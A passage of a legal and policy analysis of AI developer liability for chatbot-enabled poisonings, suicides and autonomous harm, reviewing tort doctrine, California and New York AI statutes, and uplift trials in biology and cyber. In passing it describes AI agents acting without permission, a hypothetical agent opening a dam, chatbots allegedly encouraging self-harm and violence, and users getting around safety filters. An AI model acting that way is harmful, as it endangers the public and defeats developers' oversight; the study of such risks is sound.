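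This prediction is more likely to hold for the safety plans than for a penalty case, because the plans involve no particular attacker to whom a but-for test could apply. After an attack, jurors used to California's tort instruction would naturally want to know whether the chatbot had made any difference.

SB 1047 would have been a closer case. Its supporters tied the causal phrase to tort law, and its penalties were much larger than SB 53's. Both points favour requiring a stronger factual link. But the phrase was "caused *or* materially enabled", and if a court had required but-for cause for both verbs, "enabled" would have added little beyond making clear that a criminal's decision did not excuse the developer. The 2025 RAISE text came closest to settling the question for harm inflicted by a person, because it also required "a substantial factor". Even under that text, a New York judge following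 the pattern instruction would have had no but-for sentence to read to the jury.

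## Does another person's crime break the link?

Even if a court agreed that the chatbot's advice contributed to the 120 deaths at the station, the developer would still argue that the man chose to commit murder. American judges once treated a deliberate crime almost automatically as a superseding cause, so anyone who had carelessly made the crime possible was not liable for the harm.

The old presumption has weakened but not disappeared. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction, quotes judges who wrote in 1979 that the old rule had lost its "dogmatic rigidity". It also quotes judges who wrote in 1993 that a crime will "ordinarily" supersede earlier negligence.

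The main exceptions come from sections 448 and 449 of the *Restatement (Second)*. Suppose a painter leaves a ladder against a house overnight, which is careless mainly because it might fall on someone, and a burglar uses it to reach a bedroom window. Under section 448, the burglary is a superseding cause unless the painter should have realised that someone was likely to use the ladder for such a crime. Under section 449, the hotel with the broken lock can still be liable, because the likelihood of burglary was one reason it was careless to leave the lock broken.

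Section 449 covers the man with the toxin. Releasing a chatbot that coaches poisoners is careless because a poisoner may use it. Section 448 matters in less usual cases. Suppose the developer was careless only in letting the chatbot give wrong drug doses, which is dangerous because patients may follow them, and a man uses one of those doses to kill his wife. The developer would be liable only if it should have foreseen that kind of use.

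New York courts apply the same principle. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed through a wooden barricade into a man sealing a gas main. The car also hit a kettle of boiling enamel, which set the man on fire. The contractor, which should have put up a stronger barrier, called this a freak accident and blamed the driver alone. The Court of Appeals upheld a verdict that put 55% of the liability on the contractor and 35% on the driver. The contractor was negligent because the weak barrier created a risk that a car would enter the site, and it could be held liable without having foreseen the seizure or the kettle.

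The judges contrasted this with a case about a rental car with a faulty trunk lid. The customer had stopped to fix the lid when another driver hit him. He was there because of the lid, but being hit by a car is not the usual danger of a faulty lid. The email to the landlord is similar, since it helped put the man in a position to make his toxin but did not create the danger that makes people worry about chatbots.

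The driver in *Derdiarian* was negligent rather than criminal, so the case doesn't fully settle how New York treats deliberate crimes. But the court relied on section 449, which covers crimes as well as negligence.

In California, the defendant must prove that someone else's act was a superseding cause. If that act was a crime, the developer must show that it could not reasonably have foreseen that another person "would be likely to take advantage of the situation" to commit this type of crime. "Likely" raises the same doubt as "probable" in the 2025 RAISE text. If the act was not a crime, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025) requires more, including proof that the other person's conduct was highly unusual or extraordinary and that the harm was of an unexpected kind.

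In a 1970 decision quoted in that instruction, a court noted that "extraordinary" could mean either unpredictable or outside what ordinary people do. Only the first meaning is correct. Ordinary people rarely respond to any situation with a serious crime, so under the second meaning a careless defendant would almost always escape liability. The distinction matters for chatbots because a large developer can predict that some user may respond to a chemistry lesson by poisoning a railway station, even though hardly anyone would.

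### Careless help for wrongdoers

Robert Rabin, a law professor at Stanford, called this group of cases "enabling torts" in a 1999 essay. The defendant in such a case injures nobody directly, but carelessly gives a wrongdoer the means or the opportunity. Rabin's examples included *Vince v. Wilson*, in which a great-aunt paid for a relative's car although she knew he was an unlicensed substance abuser. He crashed it, and Vermont's highest court let his injured passenger sue her.

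The *Restatement (Third)* goes furthest in accepting this idea. Section 19 provides that conduct can be careless because it foreseeably "combines with or permits" someone else's misconduct. Section 34 limits liability to the risks that made the conduct wrongful, whether the later event is a crime or a natural event such as a sinkhole. Section 37 preserves the rule that people generally have no duty to protect strangers, but only for defendants who did not help create the risk. Together, the three sections would make the case against the developer an ordinary negligence case. Jurors would decide whether the developer had been careless about poisoners and, if so, divide the damages between it and the man.

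Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, object that this is a proposal to change the law, presented as a description of it. They list many parties that knowingly or foreseeably make bad driving possible but that courts refuse to hold liable, including banks that lend money for cars, insurers that cover bad drivers, and phone makers. When a thief takes a car with the keys in the ignition and hits someone, about twice as many states bar claims against the owner as allow them. Rabin had cited a trial judge's ruling against gun manufacturers as a sign of where the law was going, but New York's highest court soon rejected the judge's view of state law.

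Their closest example to a frontier model is fertiliser. A manufacturer may know that determined terrorists can turn its product into a bomb. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of buildings damaged by such a bomb sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court rejected the suit because the manufacturer had no duty and because proximate cause was lacking. Like a chatbot, fertiliser is a mass-market product with mostly innocent uses. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't answer questions, and its manufacturer can't stop a customer halfway through making a bomb.

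That difference in control could matter a great deal under an older doctrine called *negligent entrustment*, which makes people liable for lending something dangerous, usually a car or a gun, to someone they know can't be trusted with it. Goldberg and Zipursky trace the doctrine to the lender's continuing control, which is why most states that have considered the question do not apply it to an outright sale or gift. A developer that runs its chatbot on its own computers keeps control, since it can refuse the man's next question or close his account, while one that publishes a model's weights gives control away, as a car dealer does with a car it sells. The doctrine could therefore perversely favour the developer that can no longer intervene. Against either developer, the families would also have to show that it knew, or in some states should have known, that this particular user was dangerous.

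By contrast, *Tort Law and Criminal Behavior (Guns)*, a study of gun sales and similar cases, reports in its abstract that courts have shown an "increasing tendency" to hold defendants liable for enabling crimes. The two accounts partly concern different defendants. Courts are most willing to impose liability on landlords, hotels and others with a particular relationship to the victim or the criminal, and least willing to impose it on companies that sell an ordinary product to the public. Like a fertiliser company, a chatbot developer has many customers, but it has far more control over what each of them does with its product.

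### Duty, proximate cause and aiding

Defendants escape liability for someone else's wrongdoing on different legal grounds, and many of their wins have little to do with causation.

| Doctrine | What the court has to decide about the developer | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Whether it owed care to people like those at the station at all | A judge |
| Proximate cause | Whether the poisoning was among the risks that made its conduct careless | A jury, unless only one answer is reasonable |
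| Aiding | Whether it knowingly gave substantial help to the crime | A jury, though judges often dismiss weak claims early |

*Hamilton v. Beretta Corp* (2001), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, is mainly about duty. Relatives of people killed with handguns sued 49 manufacturers, arguing that careless distribution had supplied an illegal market. A jury found three companies liable for the injuries of one survivor, whom a friend had shot with a gun that police never recovered. The court held that the manufacturers owed the survivor no duty of care in how they marketed their guns.

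The judges worried about limitless liability, since any victim of gun violence could sue. Each gun passed through at least a distributor and a retailer, and was often stolen. The plaintiffs had also failed to show that different marketing would probably have prevented the shooting, or how much the carelessly marketed guns had added to the risk from all guns. The court compared this to an earlier case in which an attacker had dragged a woman off the street into a housing project with broken locks. The landlord had a duty to protect its tenants, but not a passerby.

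The people at the railway station are like the passerby, because they had no relationship with the developer. But a chatbot developer has a weaker defence than a gun manufacturer, because it deals directly with the man and can keep a record of every question he asks. Under *Hamilton*, a manufacturer may owe a duty if it knows, or has reason to know, that certain distributors regularly supply traffickers. A New York appellate court later quoted *Hamilton* but rejected a gun company's argument that the plaintiffs had no negligence claim. A developer that ignored clear warnings about one account would resemble a manufacturer that kept supplying a dealer it knew was corrupt.

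The California Court of Appeal reached a similar result in *Modisette v. Apple Inc* (2018), in which a man using FaceTime while driving at highway speed hit a stopped car and killed a five-year-old girl. Apple had patented a way to disable such apps while the user was driving but had not installed it. The court accepted that the accident was foreseeable and that the complaint adequately alleged Apple's design was a but-for cause. But it held that Apple owed the family no duty, because the phone had merely made the driver's conduct possible and because imposing a duty might lead phone companies to block lawful uses. It rejected the claims that did not require a duty for lack of proximate cause.

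*Modisette* is useful to a chatbot developer, whose product also makes someone else's misconduct possible, but a different California appeals court limited it in June 2025. In *Ortiz v. Daimler Truck North America LLC*, a truck hit a stopped car at over 55 miles per hour and killed a woman. Daimler had left out an automatic braking system that added roughly $2,000 to the price. The trial judge had blamed the driver alone. The appeals court sent the case back, holding that an accident can have several proximate causes and that Daimler had a duty to take care in deciding whether to install the system. The judges distinguished *Modisette* as a case about two separate products, a car and a phone, in which a ruling against Apple might have created liability for everyone who sells maps, coffee or makeup to drivers.

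On that distinction, the toxin case is closer to *Modisette* because the chatbot did not release the toxin. A ruling against the chatbot's developer might also worry publishers of chemistry books. An AI agent that shuts down a power grid on its own is closer to the truck, because the developer's own product does the damage. The families at the station could still argue that the court in *Ortiz* was influenced by a cheap safety feature that Daimler had designed to prevent this kind of accident. A filter that the developer had built but switched off would be similar. But Apple also had a feature of that kind, so the feature alone can't explain the different results.

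California judges have continued to reject some duties. *Remote rental car companies do not have a duty to assess* (Axelrad, 2026) summarises a January 2026 decision about Zipcar, which rents cars through an app. A drunk driver crashed, and his injured passenger argued that Zipcar should have prevented impaired people from unlocking its cars. A chatbot developer, which also never meets its customers, could cite the decision. The families would answer that Zipcar's app receives almost no information about whether a driver is drunk, whereas the chatbot received the man's questions about his failed batches.

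A claim for *aiding and abetting* requires that the defendant knowingly helped the wrongdoer. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an anti-terrorism statute, because the group had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew the group used their platforms, but they had treated it like any other user and had not consciously taken part in the attack. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the court used the same reasoning to reject Mexico's claim that American gun manufacturers had aided dealers who supplied cartels. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers did more than sell to dealers in the usual way, knowing that some would break the law.

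The toxin families would probably lose an aiding claim for the same reason, unless the developer's staff had seen what the man was doing and chosen to keep serving him. Negligence does not require that knowledge, so a developer that defeats an aiding claim may still lose a negligence claim about the same conversation.

### Would these rules apply to the AI laws?

The 2025 RAISE text came closest to restating this part of tort law. Its special test for harm inflicted by a person resembled sections 448 and 449 but added a requirement of preventability. A New York judge would probably have used *Derdiarian* to interpret "reasonably foreseeable", so the developer need only have foreseen the general kind of crime. The text still differed from tort law. AGORA's copy applies the test to any "intervening human actor", including a careless employee or an honest user who makes a mistake. California's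 tort instructions make the defendant prove a superseding cause, while New York's attorney general would presumably have had to prove all three conditions.

SB 1047 had no such test. Calvin wrote that the bill would not override the background standard of tort law, but he was discussing a developer whose model gave a criminal no real help. He did not explain what would happen if the model helped a great deal with a crime nobody could have foreseen. The bill's liability provisions depended on reasonable care, so a judge would have considered foreseeability when deciding whether the developer had taken that care, and would have had little need for a separate rule on superseding causes.

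SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 do not mention intervening acts in their definitions of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that the ordinary common-law rules on intervening acts still apply, because legislators generally write statutes with the common law in mind. The US Supreme Court, for example, presumes that a federal statute that lets injured people sue covers only injuries that the violation proximately caused. In New York, the developer could add that the RAISE Act preserves its right to argue that another person was responsible.

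The state has the better argument. That presumption developed for statutes on who pays for an injury, whereas these definitions mainly determine what developers must assess and report. The definitions also cover expert-level assistance with a weapon, and anyone who uses that assistance to kill more than fifty people will nearly always be committing a deliberate crime. If a deliberate crime automatically broke the link, the weapons item would cover almost nothing.

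The modern rule would do much less damage because, under it, a crime does not break the link if the likelihood of that crime is what made the conduct careless. The statutes already require a "foreseeable" risk, so adopting the rule would seldom change the result. It might matter if the general risk was foreseeable but the actual crime was bizarre. Suppose a developer foresaw that its model could help people make nerve agents, and a man used that help to make a harmless-looking cleaning product that killed hundreds when customers mixed it with bleach. Under tort law, jurors might find the deaths too far from the original risk. Under SB 53, the developer could similarly argue that this was not the catastrophic risk it could have foreseen.

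New York could also argue that its legislators wanted to make intervening acts irrelevant, because they had a test for such acts in 2025 and removed it in 2026. But the deletion is weak evidence of that intent, because they replaced nearly the whole definition to match California.

The rulings on duty are the hardest to apply here. *Hamilton* and *Modisette* rest largely on judges' reluctance to create new duties, but here legislators have already created them. Goldberg and Zipursky, who strongly oppose a general tort of negligent enabling, say their argument does not address whether governments should regulate such conduct. A developer can therefore lose a case about an unreported incident even if tort law would have excused it from paying the victims.

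### When the AI acts alone

If a model attacks a power grid without supervision, there may be no criminal to blame. The *Restatement (Second)* defines a superseding cause as the act of a third person "or other force", so a developer might argue that its model had become such a force, as a sudden storm can be.

AB 316, now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants in lawsuits from arguing that AI autonomously caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with such a defence. Its nearest example was Air Canada, whose chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a bereavement discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

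The June 2025 version of the bill contained only the ban. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would exclude any evidence of how an AI system behaved. Committee staff replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their claims and that defendants could still present evidence in response. According to the California Legislature's later analysis, amendments on 2 September clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The final statute preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence of other people's fault.

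The wording is a little muddled, because evidence is not a defence and plaintiffs normally have to prove causation. The harder problem is that the forbidden argument and a permitted one may rest on the same facts. Suppose an AI agent sold for booking freight opens the gates of a dam. The developer can't argue that it isn't responsible because the agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen a freight agent going near a dam. Judges will probably let developers use a model's unexpected behaviour to dispute foreseeability or carelessness, but not as a complete defence on its own.

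That protects the developer less than it may seem. The foreseeability rules require only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable. If the developer's own safety tests showed that its agents sometimes used systems without permission, it could probably have foreseen something like the dam incident, even if not that exact one.

AB 316 applies where AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", so it fits a lawsuit by flooded homeowners better than an attorney general's claim for a penalty under SB 53. The state has little need for AB 316 in a penalty claim, because a model's autonomy helps bring an attack within SB 53's definition.

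Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote AB 316, and her office linked it to chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. AB 316 probably has little effect on those cases, because developers usually blame the user rather than the AI.

### The lawsuits over suicide and violence

Families have sued several AI companies over deaths, but no court appears to have ruled after a trial on whether a chatbot caused a death. The main rulings of 2025 and 2026 have been about other issues.

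- **Garcia v. Character Technologies, federal court in Florida.** A mother alleged that her teenage son killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds, as Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reported. Most of the claims went forward, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide what caused the death.
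- **Raine v. OpenAI, state court in San Francisco.** The parents of a 16-year-old sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as his suicide coach. OpenAI denied causing the death in its answer that November.
- **Other California suits against OpenAI.** A state court in San Francisco is handling a group of similar cases together. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says that one of its cases joined the group on 3 February 2026. It filed three more suits in the same court in October.
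- **Lyons v. OpenAI, federal court in San Francisco.** The suit concerns a murder-suicide and alleges that ChatGPT fed a mentally ill man's delusions. In April 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause it because of a similar case in state court. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as doubting that the state case would resolve the federal one. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) also reports the ruling, which did not address causation.
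- **A suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, federal court in Florida.** A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit.

The arguments in *Raine* touch on nearly every doctrine in this area. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that the full chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said the boy had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years. This argument concerns factual cause, because it suggests he might have died anyway. OpenAI also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, which mainly concerns whether the company took reasonable care. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's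 Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed the boy's misuse of the product, which could be an argument about superseding cause or about dividing the fault.

Judges traditionally treated suicide much as they treated crime, as a free act that broke the causal chain. They made exceptions, for example where the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental condition that led to the suicide. The families' best argument, that the chatbot changed what the user wanted to do or at least strengthened a wish he already had, resembles the second exception. But the man with the toxin had decided to kill before he asked about his failed batches, and the chatbot only supplied a missing skill. A ruling for the parents in *Raine* might therefore do little for the families of people he poisoned.

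The Florida State case is closer, because the user hurt other people. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. If the judge agrees that it had no duty, the case could end without a decision on whether the chatbot contributed to the shooting. Even a ruling on proximate cause would help a court interpret SB 53 only indirectly, because the legislators chose different words. But these cases may soon show how willing judges are to treat a conversation with a chatbot as a cause of what the user did next.

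### Should developers pay for misuse?

Gabriel Weil makes one of the broadest arguments for liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He argues that courts should treat training and deploying some advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, as they do blasting, so that developers would pay for resulting harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In a negligence case, a judge usually looks for a particular precaution that the developer should have taken. That approach helps little if nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model safe, and the mistake may have been releasing it.

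Weil also addresses disasters too large for any company to pay for, which ordinary damages can't deter developers from risking. He proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to such a disaster, so that the developer pays for the risk while it still has money. If the man's toxin had killed only three people because the wind changed, the developer might owe far more than compensation for those three deaths.

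Strict liability doesn't automatically cover harm caused by another person's crime, but courts have sometimes extended it that far. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site in Alaska and blew it up to hide their theft. The state's supreme court still held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable for the damage. The comparison to AI is strongest for a company whose model weights are stolen, and weaker for one that sells a chatbot to the public.

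Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey give a more cautious forecast in a 2024 primer for the research organisation RAND, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*. They conclude that developers face considerable exposure under existing law, especially if they release models without rigorous testing and safeguards. They consider it very uncertain how courts will treat third-party misuse, and expect that states may differ markedly. The cases on guns, phones and trucks support that caution. New York and California agree on most of the general principles, but a developer could win or lose in either state depending on whether a judge sees the chatbot as more like a phone or a truck.

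Goldberg and Zipursky wrote before modern chatbots, but their objection applies to chatbots too. They regard a tort as a wrong that the defendant has done to the victim, and think liability for negligent enabling reduces a tort to antisocial conduct that leads to harm. On their view, the man wronged the people at the station, and holding the developer equally responsible obscures that. A state worried about such models can still regulate them, as California, New York and Illinois have done.

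A developer might also withhold useful models or refuse harmless questions if it had to pay for all the harm done by criminals, because it earns only a small part of the value that its model creates for students, doctors and engineers. The judges in *Modisette* had a similar worry about phones. This objection is stronger against strict liability than against negligence, because under negligence a developer that takes reasonable precautions does not pay. It is also weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary crimes, since a filter against toxins inconveniences relatively few people and may prevent many deaths.

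Supporters of liability sometimes answer the fairness objection by pointing out that jurors can divide the blame, perhaps putting 95% on the man and 5% on the developer. But the man probably has no money, so the developer's share matters less than the state's rules on collecting damages. In California, a careless defendant pays only its own share of the compensation for losing a relative's love and companionship, but may have to pay all of the economic losses, including the income the dead would have earned for their families. A developer with 5% of the blame for 120 deaths could therefore owe a very large sum.

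## What evidence could show a material contribution?

The man with the toxin asked a chatbot why his batches had failed, and the answer helped him. To find out how much it helped, an investigator has to compare what he did with what he would have done without it. Researchers make a similar comparison between groups of people, before any attack has happened, to measure *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other resources available to them. Even a judge who did not require but-for cause would probably want this evidence, because it is hard to tell whether help was important without knowing what else the person could have used.

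### Compared with what, and for whom?

A developer that has tested a model only on novices can't assume that trained chemists would gain less from it. A chatbot that explains a basic laboratory technique helps a beginner a great deal and a professional chemist not at all, but the beginner is also less likely to notice its mistakes. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic wrote that several expert testers thought the model helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that people may miss errors outside their own field. In the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes.

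The baseline, the tools the control group can use, often matters even more. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-assisted novices with a control group that had the ordinary internet, with every AI tool the researchers knew of blocked. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used the same baseline. In both trials, the assisted group could use models from several companies, so the results measure what AI in general adds. An attorney general could not use them alone to show what one developer's model adds.

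Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested a single unreleased model in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). They defined "material uplift" as the gain over publicly available research and tools, but their control group had only a traditional search engine. A free, downloadable model is arguably a public tool too, and a control group with one might have done better.

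Anthropic has changed the baseline it uses to measure uplift. In trials it described in 2025, it compared its model with the internet, as the most easily accessible alternative. By April 2026, it was using the tools available in 2023, when AI models were much weaker. A fixed date keeps small increases from being overlooked as they add up. If each of ten successive models makes an attacker 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, none looks important by that comparison, but together they raise a 2% chance of success to about 5%.

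Rival models cause a similar problem. Suppose three companies sell equally good chatbots, and attackers succeed 2% of the time with a search engine and 5% with any of the three chatbots. If each developer counts the other two chatbots among the tools already available, each will find that its own adds nothing. Each finding is correct, but together the chatbots have more than doubled the attackers' chance of success. The first chatbot released provided uplift until a rival matched it, and then provided none by this measure, although it had not changed.

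If safety plans used a baseline that included rival models, every developer could excuse itself by pointing to the others. SB 53's exclusion for public information disregards what an attacker could have learned from other foundation models, which suggests that developers should leave rival models out of the baseline too. A baseline with no AI at all could count too much, because a company that releases a mediocre model when better ones are free would have to count all the help its model gives. This problem is limited, since few attackers would choose the mediocre model and the definition of catastrophic risk also requires a material risk. A careful developer could report its results against both baselines, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the choice.

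### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people try to make a toxin with a search engine, and 20 of them succeed. Another 1,000 similar people try with a search engine and a chatbot, and 50 succeed. If the chatbot never spoils an attempt that would have worked, about 20 of those 50 would have succeeded anyway, and the other 30, or 60%, needed the chatbot. If 40 people had succeeded with the search engine alone, only 10 of the 50, or 20%, would have needed the chatbot.

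If the success rate is *p* without the model and *q* with it, the share of successes that depend on the model is (*q* − *p*) / *q*. This share exceeds one half when the model more than doubles the success rate.

In a civil case, the party with the burden of proof usually has to show that its claim is more likely true than not. If a court knew only that an attacker had used the chatbot and succeeded, a 60% chance that the attack would have failed without the chatbot would be enough to find but-for cause, and a 20% chance would not. Some American courts use the same arithmetic in toxic exposure cases and look for studies in which the exposure more than doubled the risk of the disease.

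The chatbot could still have made a material contribution in the 20% case, because all 50 people may have relied on it at a dangerous step, including the 40 who would have succeeded without it. The rise from 4% to 5% is also one extra success in every 100 attempts. A developer deciding whether to release the chatbot could reasonably regard that as serious, since each success might kill more than fifty people.

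The calculation's least realistic assumption is that the chatbot never causes an attempt to fail. Hong and colleagues found that models frequently gave their participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Suppose the chatbot misleads 20 of the 40 people who would have succeeded without it, and they fail. If 50 people still succeed, 30 of them must be people who would have failed without it. The success rates are still 4% and 5%, but 60% of the successes now depend on the chatbot, so the 20% calculated earlier is a minimum.

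The calculation also assumes that the two groups are alike, but people who turn to a chatbot may be less skilled or more determined than those who don't. And it assumes that the chatbot does not change how many people try. If its encouragement leads another 1,000 people to make an attempt, and 50 of them succeed, none of those 50 successes would have happened without it. The share of successes that depends on the chatbot is then 60 out of 100, although it raises each person's chance of success only from 4% to 5%.

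### What recent trials found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned RAND to run a comparable experiment in cybersecurity, testing whether AI helps less skilled attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which gave AI tools to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The table lists this trial alongside the main ones in biology and related fields.

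| Trial | Participants and task | Control condition | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, eight weeks in a real laboratory | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | No significant difference (P = 0.76) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, biology problems on a computer | Internet without AI | 4.16 times more accurate with AI | 95% range 2.63 to 6.87; only partly randomised |
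| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, written plans for four kinds of weapon | Search engine | Confirmed material uplift for radiological weapons only | Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | PhD-level biologists, a written laboratory protocol | Internet only | Significantly better protocols with Mythos Preview | 12 people with the model, 6 without |
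| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, simulated cyberattacks | No AI | On the easiest attack, a gain of 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical users | Generally not statistically significant |

The laboratory trial is the closest of these to physical work, but its main result is weak evidence either way. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculate that, with so few finishers, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled results across all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. By the formula above, about 30% of successes with AI would then depend on it, with a range from none to 62%. The trial result is therefore consistent with a true share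 above or below one half.

The numbers were clearer for one task. About 69% of the AI group kept cells growing, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The ratio between those rates is almost exactly the ratio of 5% to 4% in the worked example. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

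The trial leaves much unproved about real attacks. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. The participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into a complete project. They were mostly undergraduates paid by the hour, and they used models from mid-2025. There is little other hands-on evidence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory that made the same comparison among staff with no laboratory experience. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven large developers in July 2025 and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people writing plans.

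AI helped much more with biology problems on a computer. If the figure of 4.16 is a ratio of correct answers, roughly three quarters of the assisted novices' correct answers depended on AI. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the assisted novices beat experts who had only the internet. But models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices did not get the most out of them. Zhang and colleagues did not test laboratory work, and the two biology trials suggest that a large gain in knowledge may become a small gain in the laboratory. A developer that tests only knowledge could overestimate its model's contribution to a physical attack.

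Gupta and colleagues examined written plans. Some participants planned with a search engine on the first day and revised with the model on the second, while others used the model from the start. In all four weapon categories, experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. Yet the researchers confirmed material uplift in only one category, so expert-level help does not always make a plan much better. A model could therefore give the "expert-level assistance" that SB 53 mentions without making a material contribution. Nobody carried out the plans, so the graders' estimates of success are opinions. The company retrained the model and improved its filters before a wider release, and a second round of tests found no material uplift.

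Anthropic's trials are much smaller. The biologists who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, each of which would have ruined the procedure, and none produced a complete protocol. Five attempts by the model alone averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists seem to have added little. Anthropic stresses that even a perfect protocol would leave difficult laboratory work to do. In June 2026, Anthropic asked five teams of three non-experts to plan a biological catastrophe using Claude Mythos 5. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic also reports significant uplift on chemical tasks over people who had only the internet, but gives no figures.

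The June card also describes a harmless exercise in which teams used the model to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists outscored all three teams that included specialists. The teams took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No team did the work without AI, so the time saved is the graders' guess. Expert opinion can vary widely on such questions. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts about Mythos 5.1 in September, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four for uplift.

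In the cyber trial, almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained 18 points on the easiest attack, but without the underlying rates, that gain doesn't show what share of the successes depended on AI. If their success rate rose from 2% to 20%, 90% of the successes depended on AI, but if it rose from 70% to 88%, only about 20% did. The novices gained most at the beginning of an attack. Aguirre and colleagues think AI may have given them the basic skills or the motivation to continue, so it could lead more people to attempt attacks as well as help those who would have tried anyway.

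In that trial, the models refused requests from half of the people with AI, but Anthropic's biology trials used versions without safeguards, and the laboratory trial was run with the models' safety filters off. Trials with safeguards are better evidence of what an ordinary customer can do with a public product, while trials without them are better evidence of what a thief could do with a stolen copy, or a persistent user who finds a way around the filters.

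RAND's result was out of date within months, because the trial ended in January 2026 and mainly tested chatbots from 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, using models available that April. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and its instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. If a novice now solves one of the harder challenges, that almost certainly depends on the agent, since hardly anyone had managed it before. However, the challenges had no defenders, and a real company might notice the intrusion and stop it.

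### Do companies set a stricter test than the law?

Several companies' thresholds require a larger contribution than SB 53 seems to. Gupta and colleagues observe that the big developers all tie their release decisions to risk thresholds, but define and test those thresholds in very different ways.

Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon. "Significantly" sounds slightly stronger than "materially", though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic says it cannot be fully confident whether a model passes this threshold, and treats its recent models as if they do. It applies real-time filters to them and restricts who can be exempt. So in practice, this threshold is probably no stricter than the law.

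The company's threshold for new types of weapon is now stricter. In April 2026 it also required only that a model "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams. Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, many models already met this threshold because they made such teams more productive in general, and said it would probably change the wording. By September, a model had to "functionally substitute" for the few specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A model could save such a team a year of work, which most people would call a material contribution, without replacing any of those specialists.

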